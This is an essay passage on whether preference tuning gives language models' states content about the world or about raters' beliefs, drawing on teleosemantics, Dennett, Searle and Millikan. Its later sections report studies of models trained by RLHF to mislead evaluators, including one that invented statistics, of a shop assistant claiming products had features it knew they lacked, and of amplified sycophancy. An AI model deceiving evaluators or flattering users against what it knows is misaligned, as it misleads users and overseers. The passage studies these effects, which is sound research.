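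The two models would give the same probabilities for every prompt, so no test of their behaviour or activations could tell them apart. The difference would show only in their training records. This is a problem if content is supposed to explain what a model does. The best reply uses Dretske's distinction between what triggers behaviour now and what explains why a state came to control it. The same state would produce "Canberra" in both models, but only in the first would it do so partly because raters preferred accurate answers.

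Søgaard objected that feedback might leave an excellent model's parameters unchanged and yet supposedly give its words reference. DPO would almost never leave the parameters unchanged, because the weight on each pair starts at 0.05 whatever probability the model already gives to the right answer. Even a model that printed "Canberra" 99.9 per cent of the time would change, unless the effects of different pairs cancelled out. But this only partly answers the objection, because a minute change seems hardly better than no change as a source of content. If a short period of training only begins to establish functions, it may be better to think of content as coming in degrees than to look for the update at which it appears.

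### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that text and feedback can connect a model's words to things without a camera or a body. They also hold that a camera or a body would not be sufficient, because a state must have the right history of selection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first example is CLIP, a 2021 model trained on captioned pictures. Training makes the vectors for a picture and its caption more similar, and the vectors for mismatched pairs less similar. This connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but it only links one representation to another. They doubt that CLIP's states refer to dogs, because training sets no standard beyond matching pictures with captions.

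This seems hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs could be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. CLIP could also succeed by using details of images unrelated to what people see in them, as agents did in the referential games they could win with random noise. But a language model could likewise predict text from accidental patterns in words. In both cases, we would need to find out which states the network uses and why training preserved them, so matching does not seem a worse starting point than prediction.

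Some later systems, such as Flamingo, connect an image network to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. On this account, the language model keeps any content it had, and the link to images adds none. The same applies to SayCan, a 2022 robot system. When asked for help with a spilled drink, its language model can break the job into steps such as finding a sponge, while separate software controls the robot's movements. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot gave its states no new function.

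Other systems use a single network for much more of the job. RT-2 and OpenVLA began as models trained on text and images, which their developers then trained to turn pictures and instructions into robot actions. A state that tracks a cup's position might gain influence in this training because it helps the robot pick up the cup. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer models of this kind, including Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Training for these models combines images and language with data on the robot's own body and movements, and it selects at least some states because they help the robot act successfully.

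Robots trained to grip objects are better cases for the argument than a rater's choice between sentences, because whether a gripper holds a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But this advantage depends on the method of training. If a network learns by copying recorded movements, training scores it on how closely it matches the recordings, and a person must have chosen recordings in which the gripper held the cup.

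The post also raises two questions that the argument leaves open. Many systems now combine a language model with search, memory and other tools, and it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model, to one module or to the whole system. The second question is whether a model's states match human concepts at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's history is so unlike ours that its states may sort things into categories that no human concept matches. In the Canberra example, training could favour a state that tracks a mixture of political importance and frequency of mention. That state would have content, but there might be no English word for that content.

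### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if human feedback, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Models write impressive text before any human feedback, and people ask whether models mean anything because their text is impressive. Grindrod concludes that whatever gives their output meaning should be more central to how they work.

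Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is does not determine whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content, while a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. A procedure that adds little to a model's abilities can still introduce a new standard of correctness. The reply succeeds against the objection as Grindrod states it. Models' abilities also now depend increasingly on fine-tuning, according to the post.

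A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Preference data covers only some subjects, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the tuning emphasised factual accuracy. Suppose the comparisons included many capitals but nothing about uranium. The model's states about Canberra might have content from feedback while its states about uranium had none, although pre-training had shaped both the same way and the model was equally reliable about both.

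Feedback might select how a model uses stored information in its answers, rather than selecting each stored item. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference tuning as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's much wider knowledge and abilities. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to be aware of it, but not to state it as true in half of its answers. On this picture, the model already encodes both the fact and the misconception, and feedback changes which one it expresses.

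A defender of the argument could accept this and say that the items get their functions from the system they belong to. A frog's visual system can represent a speck in a position where no ancestor saw one, because evolution selected the system for locating specks in general. Similarly, feedback on capitals might have strengthened a general mechanism for retrieving facts, which the model also uses to retrieve facts about uranium. Whether a model has such a mechanism is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

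### Accuracy as an aim and as a cause

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges consider only truth, so accuracy explains every preference by stipulation. Real responses differ in many ways. Step 2 requires accuracy to have made the difference, but even if developers aim at accuracy, something else may explain why judges prefer one response.

In some cases, human feedback cannot have connected a model's states to the world. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a set of 387,287 artificially generated response pairs, of which 85.2 per cent differed only in style. In those style-only pairs, a state that carried information about the facts could not help a model tell the better response from the worse one.

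In other data, accuracy correlates with a simpler property. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can teach a model to give much shorter answers. To limit this effect, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent. Without such a restriction, a state that tracked length could gain influence in the same way as the state that tracked fame in the example of the capitals, even though the preferred response was more accurate.

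Long answers cause another problem, because a rater's choice applies to the whole response. Suppose the preferred biography of a scientist has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has six true and four false. Standard DPO trains the model towards all of the first biography, including its two false sentences, and away from all of the second, including its six true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response. This comes much closer to what step 2 describes. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a more basic mismatch between people's preferences and the facts by adding a factuality label to each response.

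The source of the labels also matters. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), an early example of this work, describes two ways to score responses for factual accuracy without human judges. One measures a response's consistency with reference texts, so the facts can influence training through whoever wrote those texts. The other uses the model's own confidence in its claims, so the facts can influence training only through what the model has already learned. This second method rewards the model for making claims it is confident in, which improves accuracy only if its confidence is a good guide to the truth.

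Preference tuning can work against accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) distinguishes uncertain errors, to which a model gives a probability of about 0.35, from confident errors, to which it gives at least 0.95. It reports that preference tuning can turn uncertainty about facts into confident errors. The DPO formula helps to explain this, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, however confident the model already is. A state that leads to such errors can still have content, since states can misrepresent. But the errors show that we can't infer what training has selected from the developers' wish for accuracy alone.

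Step 2 holds for a particular state only if the facts affected which responses raters preferred and the state gained influence because it matched those facts. Pairs that differ only in a fact, like the sentences about Canberra and Sydney, are well suited to producing this result, as long as the more famous city is not always the right answer. Researchers could check by training two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with the raters' real choices and the other with the choices shuffled. If the state gained as much influence in both copies, its information about capitals would not explain the gain.

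## Does reward select for facts or for raters' beliefs?

Shuffling the raters' choices would show whether a state gained influence because it matched those choices, but not why the raters made them. A rater who prefers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" does so because of a belief about Australia, so during preference tuning the fact can affect the model only through that belief. A state that gains influence by matching the raters' choices could be about which city is the capital or about which city raters think is the capital.

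### What a verdict lets through

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes that reward selects for raters' beliefs. It argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' condition on a state's selection history. On its account, the activation vectors of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects representation "toward human beliefs", which people express in text and in their annotations of outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold the opposite view, that tuning for accuracy selects states about the world. The ICML paper also argues that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, so it doesn't infer that models are incompetent.

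Cojocariu grants that training selects some of a model's internal states but asks what it selects them for. If a frog's detector fails to track flies, the frog goes hungry, so the flies themselves affect whether the detector is selected. Facts about Canberra have no such direct effect on a language model. Training keeps the outputs that raters approve of, and although raters care about facts, they judge a piece of text against their own beliefs and give it a single score. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters' connection to it.

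In Cojocariu's illustration, settlers take a model trained on Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps advising them to step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing. The example shows that the model doesn't respond to changes in its surroundings, whereas a frog responds when a fly moves. But teleosemantics bases content on past selection, and a frog moved to a laboratory full of pellets can still misrepresent them. The model's advice would likewise be a mistake about Mars, which is possible only if the advice has content.

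*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees in principle that a model continues to represent the world, because people can freely alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts. That is true, but representation does not require such a guarantee. Dretske's bacteria represent without one, since someone with a bar magnet can mislead them just as easily. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, which their developers construct through their choices. If so, a rater's verdict helps to define what counts as appropriate, whether or not the verdict is correct.

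### A thousand comparisons

Whether reward favours facts or raters' beliefs depends on the cases where the two differ. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between a true sentence and a false one, and the model has two states that could guide its answers. One is a fact state, which always favours the true sentence, and the other is a belief state, which favours whichever sentence people like these raters are likely to believe. The model can estimate what they are likely to believe from the misconceptions in its training text.

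| Raters' errors | Choices the fact state matches | Choices the belief state matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 predictable errors | 950 | 1,000 |
| 50 unpredictable errors | 950 | 950 |

If the raters make no errors, the states always agree and the reward can't favour either. If the raters share misconceptions on 50 of the questions, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, only the belief state matches their choices on those questions. In the last row, the 50 errors are slips, such as clicking the wrong button or misremembering an obscure date. These slips can't be predicted from the question, so neither state matches the raters' choices there.

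The number of errors therefore matters less than whether the model can predict them. With 200 random errors, both states would score 800, but with ten shared misconceptions, the belief state would score 1,000 and the other state 990.

A small lead takes a long time to have its full effect. Let c be the fact state and d the belief state, each equal to 1 or −1, and let the model's output be uc + vd. The target t is the rater's choice, and the loss is ½(t − uc − vd)². With 50 predictable errors, d always equals t, while c equals t 950 times and differs 50 times, so the average of ct is 0.9, as is the average of cd. In one step of gradient descent, the average change is

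η(0.9 − u − 0.9v) for u, and η(1 − 0.9u − v) for v.

If both weights start at zero and the learning rate η is 0.1, then u is about 0.40 and v about 0.58 after 20 steps, and u is about 0.003 and v about 0.997 after 500 steps. Both weights grow at first because the two states agree on 950 questions. The other 50 questions later shift nearly all the weight to the belief state. Developers usually limit how far preference tuning can move a model, so a fact state could keep much of its influence even when raters share misconceptions.

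The same difficulty arises in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described it as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and train the system to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The system could earn the reward by reporting what it represents, or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. These answers differ if a thief fools the camera, but then the people would reward the wrong one.

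### Swapping two cities

In the table, we assumed that the fact state is about cities and capitals. But verdicts on whole sentences would not determine what their words stand for, even if every verdict matched the facts.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Suppose they assent to "Gavagai?" exactly when a rabbit is present. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts and stages. Putnam went further in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), showing how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing whether the sentence is true.

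In a two-city example, Canberra and Sydney are each other's partners. In the swapped scheme, "Canberra" names Sydney and "Sydney" names Canberra. The predicate "is the capital" applies to any city whose partner is the capital, and "is larger than" relates two cities if the first's partner is larger than the second's.

| Sentence | What it says in the swapped scheme | Truth value in both schemes |
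|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital" | Sydney's partner is the capital | True |
| "Sydney is the capital" | Canberra's partner is the capital | False |
| "Sydney is larger than Canberra" | Canberra's partner is larger than Sydney's partner | True |

The method works for any number of objects. Let p be a rule that rearranges the objects without sending two to the same place. If a name referred to an object o, it now refers to p(o). If a predicate applied to certain objects, it now applies to the objects that p assigns to them. The predicate therefore applies to p(o) exactly when it used to apply to o. Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "every". Ten objects allow 3,628,799 rearrangements besides the ordinary scheme.

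A reward that depends only on whether a sentence is true is therefore the same under every such scheme. A change in the facts would not distinguish the schemes either. If Australia's government moved to Sydney, "Canberra is the capital" would become false under both schemes at once. The swapped scheme formally resembles English*, the imagined language in which people write the same sentences as we do but mean different things.

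The argument also applies to people, if the truth of their sentences is the only evidence about what their words stand for. Causal theorists say there is other evidence. People write "Canberra" because of dealings with Canberra, and no similar history connects their use of the name with Sydney. Putnam replied that the swap can also reinterpret the word "cause". Michael Devitt and David Lewis answered that, on a causal theory, the causal relation itself fixes reference, whatever anyone's description of it means. This seems right. If so, ratings of whole sentences cannot be the only source of a model's reference. The history of the words, or of the states that respond to them, has to exclude the swapped schemes.

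### Approval without correctness

The rest of the evidence concerns facts and beliefs, since experimenters can make the two differ. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether a person judges it correct, and both from the score that training uses to imitate that judgement.

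In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

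After RLHF, approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, this rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent on questions about passages and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on programs. One model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the statistics persuaded an evaluator to agree. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

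These numbers need a large qualification, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model for the passage task never received the passage. The model being trained saw only a shortened passage, and in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the missing part contained information needed to choose the right answer. When they reran the original set-up, trained models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

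RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent when Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, but their result still removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It also illustrates why access to the facts matters, since a reward model without the passage can favour an argument that sounds convincing but cannot check whether the answer fits the passage.

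Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied feedback from people who could not check the facts at the time. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped customers who could see only the price of each product. The researchers gave the assistant information that confirmed the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, confirmed that it lacked the feature, or left this open, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

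| Assistant's information | Said the product had the feature before RLHF | Said so after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The figures are for Llama-3-8B, and another language model classified the assistant's statements. The training aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction, which depended on what they believed about the product before they could find out whether it was true. More than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating. The model kept some sensitivity to the facts, since it still said that a product had the feature 30 percentage points more often when that was true than when it was false. But the association between the information and the claims, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

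This is a severe case of predictable error. If customers like being told that a cheap product has what they want, and they can't check, a model can earn their approval without using what it knows about the product. The training objective also differs from one in which judges look up each claim and rank responses only for accuracy.

### When the prompt reveals the belief

Users often state their beliefs. If someone writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", the model doesn't have to estimate what that person believes. On some platforms, the user is also the rater. In Chatbot Arena, the source of the data for Wen and colleagues' general reward model, users write the prompts and choose between two responses.

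Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's view at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Training on such data need not make models more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons.

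Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition from the ideal solution to RLHF. Suppose a user has stated a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability q. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the model's agreeing responses, where r is the reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let m₀ be the same average over its other responses. Training changes the probability of agreement by

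q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀.

Agreement becomes more likely exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose the model agrees that Sydney is the capital 20 per cent of the time, every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction, and β is 0.5. Agreement then rises to about 65 per cent. If the model had agreed only 0.1 per cent of the time, the same reward would raise agreement to about 0.7 per cent. A model that already answers confidently regardless of what the user believes is therefore much harder to make sycophantic.

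A higher average score for corrections may not prevent the problem. If every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time, agreement averages only 0.5. With β at 5, m₁ is about 1.17 and m₀ about 1.22, so agreement becomes less likely. With β at 1, the rare scores of 5 make up most of m₁, which is about 15.7 while m₀ is about 2.7, so agreement becomes more likely. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward between agreement and correction were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

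Training can thus give more influence to a state that responds to the user's stated view and less to one that responds to the facts. This strongly supports the second row of the table of 1,000 comparisons, if raters favour agreement. It gives no reason to expect the same result on subjects where raters know the answer and correct the user.

### What changes inside the model

The experiments so far show changes in what models say. Training could produce these changes by altering a state that tracked the facts so that it tracks raters' beliefs instead. It could also leave that state unchanged and give another state more control over the output, as in the calculation with u and v. The claim that fine-tuning redirects representation is easiest to defend if training alters the states themselves.

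Liang and colleagues compared the shop assistant's claims with the probability it gave to the same statements in multiple-choice questions, which they treat as its internal belief. Their index of indifference to truth is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its measured beliefs perfectly and 1 if there is no linear relation between them. A model that consistently stated the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because it would be lying rather than indifferent to the truth. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it. That fits a weaker link between the model's beliefs and its claims better than it fits a change in what the model's states are about. But the beliefs were measured from multiple-choice answers,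 which are also outputs, and a model could have different states for shop conversations and for test questions.

Probes read a model's activations directly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science questions and recorded the answers. They then asked again, adding a message in which a supposed expert stated an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the researchers counted it as a sycophantic lie. They tested whether probes could distinguish these switches from cases where the model kept its own answer.

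Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions and facts about the world, and tested them on the sycophantic lies. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a random lie as more likely to be a lie than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.74 on the pre-trained versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

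The chat models therefore still carried information about whether they were giving up their own answer, but it was arranged less like their information about ordinary truth and falsehood. This is some evidence that later training changes the states themselves. It doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the change, because a chat model goes through several kinds of further training. It also doesn't show which states control the answers. Pushing activations along the direction common to all kinds of truth slightly worsened the models' performance, while pushing along directions specific to one kind increased their confidence in correct answers.

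Another of their data sets separates truth from expectation. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements go against what the user expects, and the researchers label them as lies. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank truths as lies. The probe had apparently learned to detect truth even though its labels depended on expectation, so the model's activations still distinguished truth from expectation.

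*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its probes use activations at the end of a sentence to predict the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's wrong answer. Such a probe measures which answer the model favors and by how much, but it can't determine whether this comes from a state about the facts, a state about the user, or both.

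These findings favour the view that a state about the facts can survive feedback but lose control over the model's answers. If a state's content depends on what it was selected for, the surviving state would keep whatever function pre-training gave it. A state that gained control because it matched people's beliefs would be a better candidate for representing those beliefs. Fine-tuning may therefore redirect representation in the states that govern a model's answers but not in other states of the same model.

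### Do the facts explain the verdicts?

Facts can affect reward by causing raters' beliefs. Raters believe that Canberra is Australia's capital because it is, and they would have rewarded another answer if the government sat elsewhere. On Williams's account, success depends on whatever stabilised a system's behaviour, so the fact can count as part of what stabilised the model's behaviour even though a belief came between it and the reward. Neander argues that a frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to a speck. Similarly, a model might respond to people's beliefs as a means of responding to the world.

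This reply works well when the raters are right, because the fact explains their beliefs and their beliefs explain their choices, so neither explanation excludes the other. It works less well when the raters share a misconception. In the example with 50 predictable errors, the fact state and the belief state match the other 950 choices equally often. Only the 50 errors explain why reward selects the belief state over the fact state, and the facts did not produce those errors.

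Dretske's requirement that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing suggests a remedy. One rater might know that Canberra is the capital from living there, another from reading the constitution and a third from watching a broadcast from Parliament. Their verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence, but all three depend on the fact that Canberra is the capital. A state that keeps matching verdicts as the evidence varies is therefore less likely to be about any one kind of evidence.

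However, the raters' shared belief is also common to all three cases. Variety helps to exclude that belief only by making shared errors rarer or harder to predict. If three raters are each independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong in about 7 comparisons in 1,000, but if all three learned the same misconception from the same book, the majority will be wrong every time it comes up. Developers would do better to find the questions on which raters share an error and check the answers against other evidence. If they corrected all 50 shared errors in the example, the fact state would win by 1,000 to 950.

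### How precise must the content be?

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific, explanatory theories. On this approach, scientists need not choose between two descriptions of what a state represents if both explain and predict a system's behaviour equally well.

Suppose we interpret a model's word "Canberra" as naming Sydney and its word "capital" as applying to the city swapped with the capital. We couldn't use this interpretation to predict anything about the model without first undoing the swap. The ordinary interpretation is simpler and fits the causal explanation of how people came to write the words, so we have good reason to prefer it. But this reasoning doesn't settle whether a state is about facts or raters' beliefs, because those two interpretations predict different behaviour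 when raters are wrong. If a retrained model's answers change with the raters' misconception while the facts stay the same, we need to explain why.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may not match human concepts. If so, feedback could favour a state that tracks something like what a fairly careful person would accept after a quick check, rather than the fact or the typical rater's belief. Such a state would usually match the facts about famous capitals but would sometimes follow a persistent misconception.

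The belief that Canberra is the capital is itself about Canberra, so a state that represented this belief, including its subject, might still be connected to the city. A state that tracked only which string of letters earns approval would lack that connection. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing the wording while keeping the belief the same, for example by asking where Australia's Parliament sits, and checking whether the same state still guides the answer.

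## Whether the content belongs to the supervisor or to the model

Suppose feedback gives one of a model's states content, so that the state is about Canberra. The raters were already thinking of Canberra when they made their choices, so a sceptic can say that the content is really theirs and the model's state has it only through them.

The claim that the content belongs to the supervisor, like the charge of "merely derived" meaning, could mean that the content comes from people's thoughts or that it depends on somebody interpreting it now. The thoughts of a child who grows up among English speakers owe a great deal to those speakers, but they are still about things when nobody is there to interpret them.

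### Searle on tools

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that we find it natural to say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or an automatic door knows when to open, because tools are extensions of our purposes. He argues that a programmed computer, like a car or an adding machine, literally understands nothing. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but the symbol stands for a number only for the people who program or use the computer.

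On this view, the model's "Canberra" would depend on a present interpreter as well as on people in the past. But Searle's main target is the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He points out that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer made of toilet paper and small stones. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that a program is not enough. They think the history of training gives a network its content, so they deny content even to a network that has a trained model's parameters by chance.

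Searle would still object, because he regards aboutness as a biological phenomenon, like lactation, and thinks that only a machine with the causal powers of a brain could produce it. He compares computer understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. But a model's training is a real process, not a simulated one, and it strengthens some states and weakens others. Searle does not say what the brain does that such a process could not.

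### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) traces his reply to a conversation with Jerry Fodor. Dennett had suggested discussing a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug. Fodor answered that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived content.

Dennett explains why this seems obvious. An encyclopedia has content only because people made it for their own use. Putting its text into a computer that answers questions does not seem to change that, and neither does giving a computer a goal of its own, such as winning at chess. Dennett calls this reasoning a persuasive theme rather than an argument, and returns to the vending machine to test it.

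Dennett describes a machine whose coin detector, which he calls a two-bitser, is built to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state, Q. Some slugs also put it into Q, and physics explains both cases equally well. Accepting the quarter is a success and accepting the slug is a mistake only because of the shared purpose of the people who design, own and use the detector.

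Someone then moves the detector to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish them. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the detector into the same physical state as a US quarter does. But in Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa counts as a success and accepting a US quarter counts as a mistake.

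Dennett asks what the machine's state means when it receives its first quarter-balboa after ten years of detecting quarters. Following Ruth Millikan, he says it depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is already correct. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states acquire their new content only once somebody notices the machine is useful and puts it to use.

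Preference tuning might have a similar effect on a state that pre-training has already shaped. Suppose pre-training kept the state because it helped predict which city's name comes next, and feedback then strengthened it because it helped the model name capitals correctly. If a text's writer wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, favouring "Sydney" in that text would be a success by the pre-training standard but a failure by the feedback standard.

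The comparison is limited because the franchise holder knows what a quarter-balboa is and chooses the detector to recognize it, whereas nobody chooses a model's activation patterns. Raters see only the model's responses, and their purposes affect its states only through their choices. So the developers' purpose is a less direct guide to a state's content than the franchise holder's purpose is to the meaning of Q.

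Ruyant's example shows that a new use does not always bring new content. Someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Unlike the franchise holder, this person has not found that the map works in the new place and kept it for that reason. Similarly, a reader who takes "Canberra" in a model's answer to mean Sydney has misread it.

### Are people artefacts too?

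In Dennett's next example, someone who wants to be alive in the year 2401 sleeps in a capsule inside a giant robot, which has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for four centuries. The sleeper can't give instructions, so the robot has to form its own plans, and some of these may be bad for the sleeper. Those who think that artefacts have only derived content must say the same of the robot.

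But Richard Dawkins describes living things, including people, as "survival machines" that natural selection designed to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's content is derived because the robot exists to preserve something else, then our content is derived too.

One reply is that the robot's content goes back to a designer who had thoughts, whereas ours goes back to genes, which have none, and to natural selection, which Dennett himself stresses does not represent anything. But this difference in history gives no reason to think that the robot's states depend on an interpreter now, since the sleeper interprets nothing for four hundred years.

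Dennett also concludes that there may be no fact about what a state means if its history supports several interpretations equally well. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show the tribe some acetylene, a related gas, and the tribe calls it "glug" as well. Dennett thinks nothing determines whether this is a mistake. If he is right, showing that a model's content is indeterminate would not show that it is borrowed, because the content of people's thoughts can be indeterminate too.

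Fred Dretske sided with Searle about existing computers. But in a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske says that we could in principle build an artefact that acquired original content through learning, though not one that had it from the start. A trained network seems to be this kind of artefact, provided that its training gives its states functions in the way Dretske required.

Fodor objected that any line between a learning period and the later period of use would be arbitrary. Language models have a fairly clear line, when developers stop changing the parameters and release the model, but it matters little because a response can already be wrong during training. Dennett objected that if learning can give a state content, natural selection can do the same for innate states. Anyone who thinks that a frog can misrepresent a pellet already accepts this.

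### Functions that come from a maker

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, sets out how a tool gets its function. Roughly, an item has the function of doing something if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did this, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of something that itself has the function of getting this done, and that normally does so by producing items of this kind.

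An item that meets the latter condition has what Millikan calls a derived proper function. A tool can get one from its maker's intention. Millikan holds that intentions have functions that match their contents, so an intention to open cans has the function of getting cans opened. If someone carries out this intention by making a can opener, the can opener has the function of opening cans, even if it works on an entirely new principle and has never opened one. Driftwood that happens to be shaped like an oar has no such function.

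A model could likewise derive the function of giving accurate answers from its developers' intentions. Its internal states are a harder case, because developers don't design them individually and usually don't know what they are. But developers do intend the training program to make models accurate. If the program normally does this by producing states that carry information about the facts, those states could derive a function from the program's function.

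The same state may also have a function that comes from what training selected, and this can conflict with the function the developers intended. If raters share a misconception, a state that follows their mistaken belief does what training selected it to do, but not what the developers built the program to do. The developers can call the resulting answer a mistake because it fails their purpose, but this does not show that the state represents the fact rather than the raters' belief.

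A derived function does not depend on continued interpretation. A can opener that nobody remembers is still for opening cans. A derived function also need not come from an intention. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that such functions help to explain new contents and that the products of selection within one lifetime can have them.

### True by design

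Samuel Wheeler applies Millikan's idea to language models in an essay for the online journal nonsite (manuscript dated 28 October 2025). He argues, against Koch's account of names, that training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. He still thinks that a model's answers are true or false, because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences.

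Wheeler's thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its designers meant the display to state the temperature, so the display is true when the temperature is 70.3 degrees. In another example, Wheeler shares an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler attributes this to standing intentions that the bank and its clients share, which Searle calls collective intentionality.

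The content of a thermostat's display, for example, comes from people but does not depend on anyone being there to read it. If the sensor broke overnight, the display could be false before anyone looked at it. Such content is more than ersatz meaning, which consists only in how readers could interpret a string.

The example is less helpful about reference, because an intention to state truths presupposes that the sentences already mean something. The thermostat's designers could decide that its digits stood for degrees Fahrenheit, but ChatGPT's developers made no such decision about "Canberra" and relied on its existing meaning in English. Wheeler suggests that the model treats names somewhat like detailed descriptions built from patterns in the text. But this gives the wrong result for Luke's "Peano", because the only description Luke has fits Gödel.

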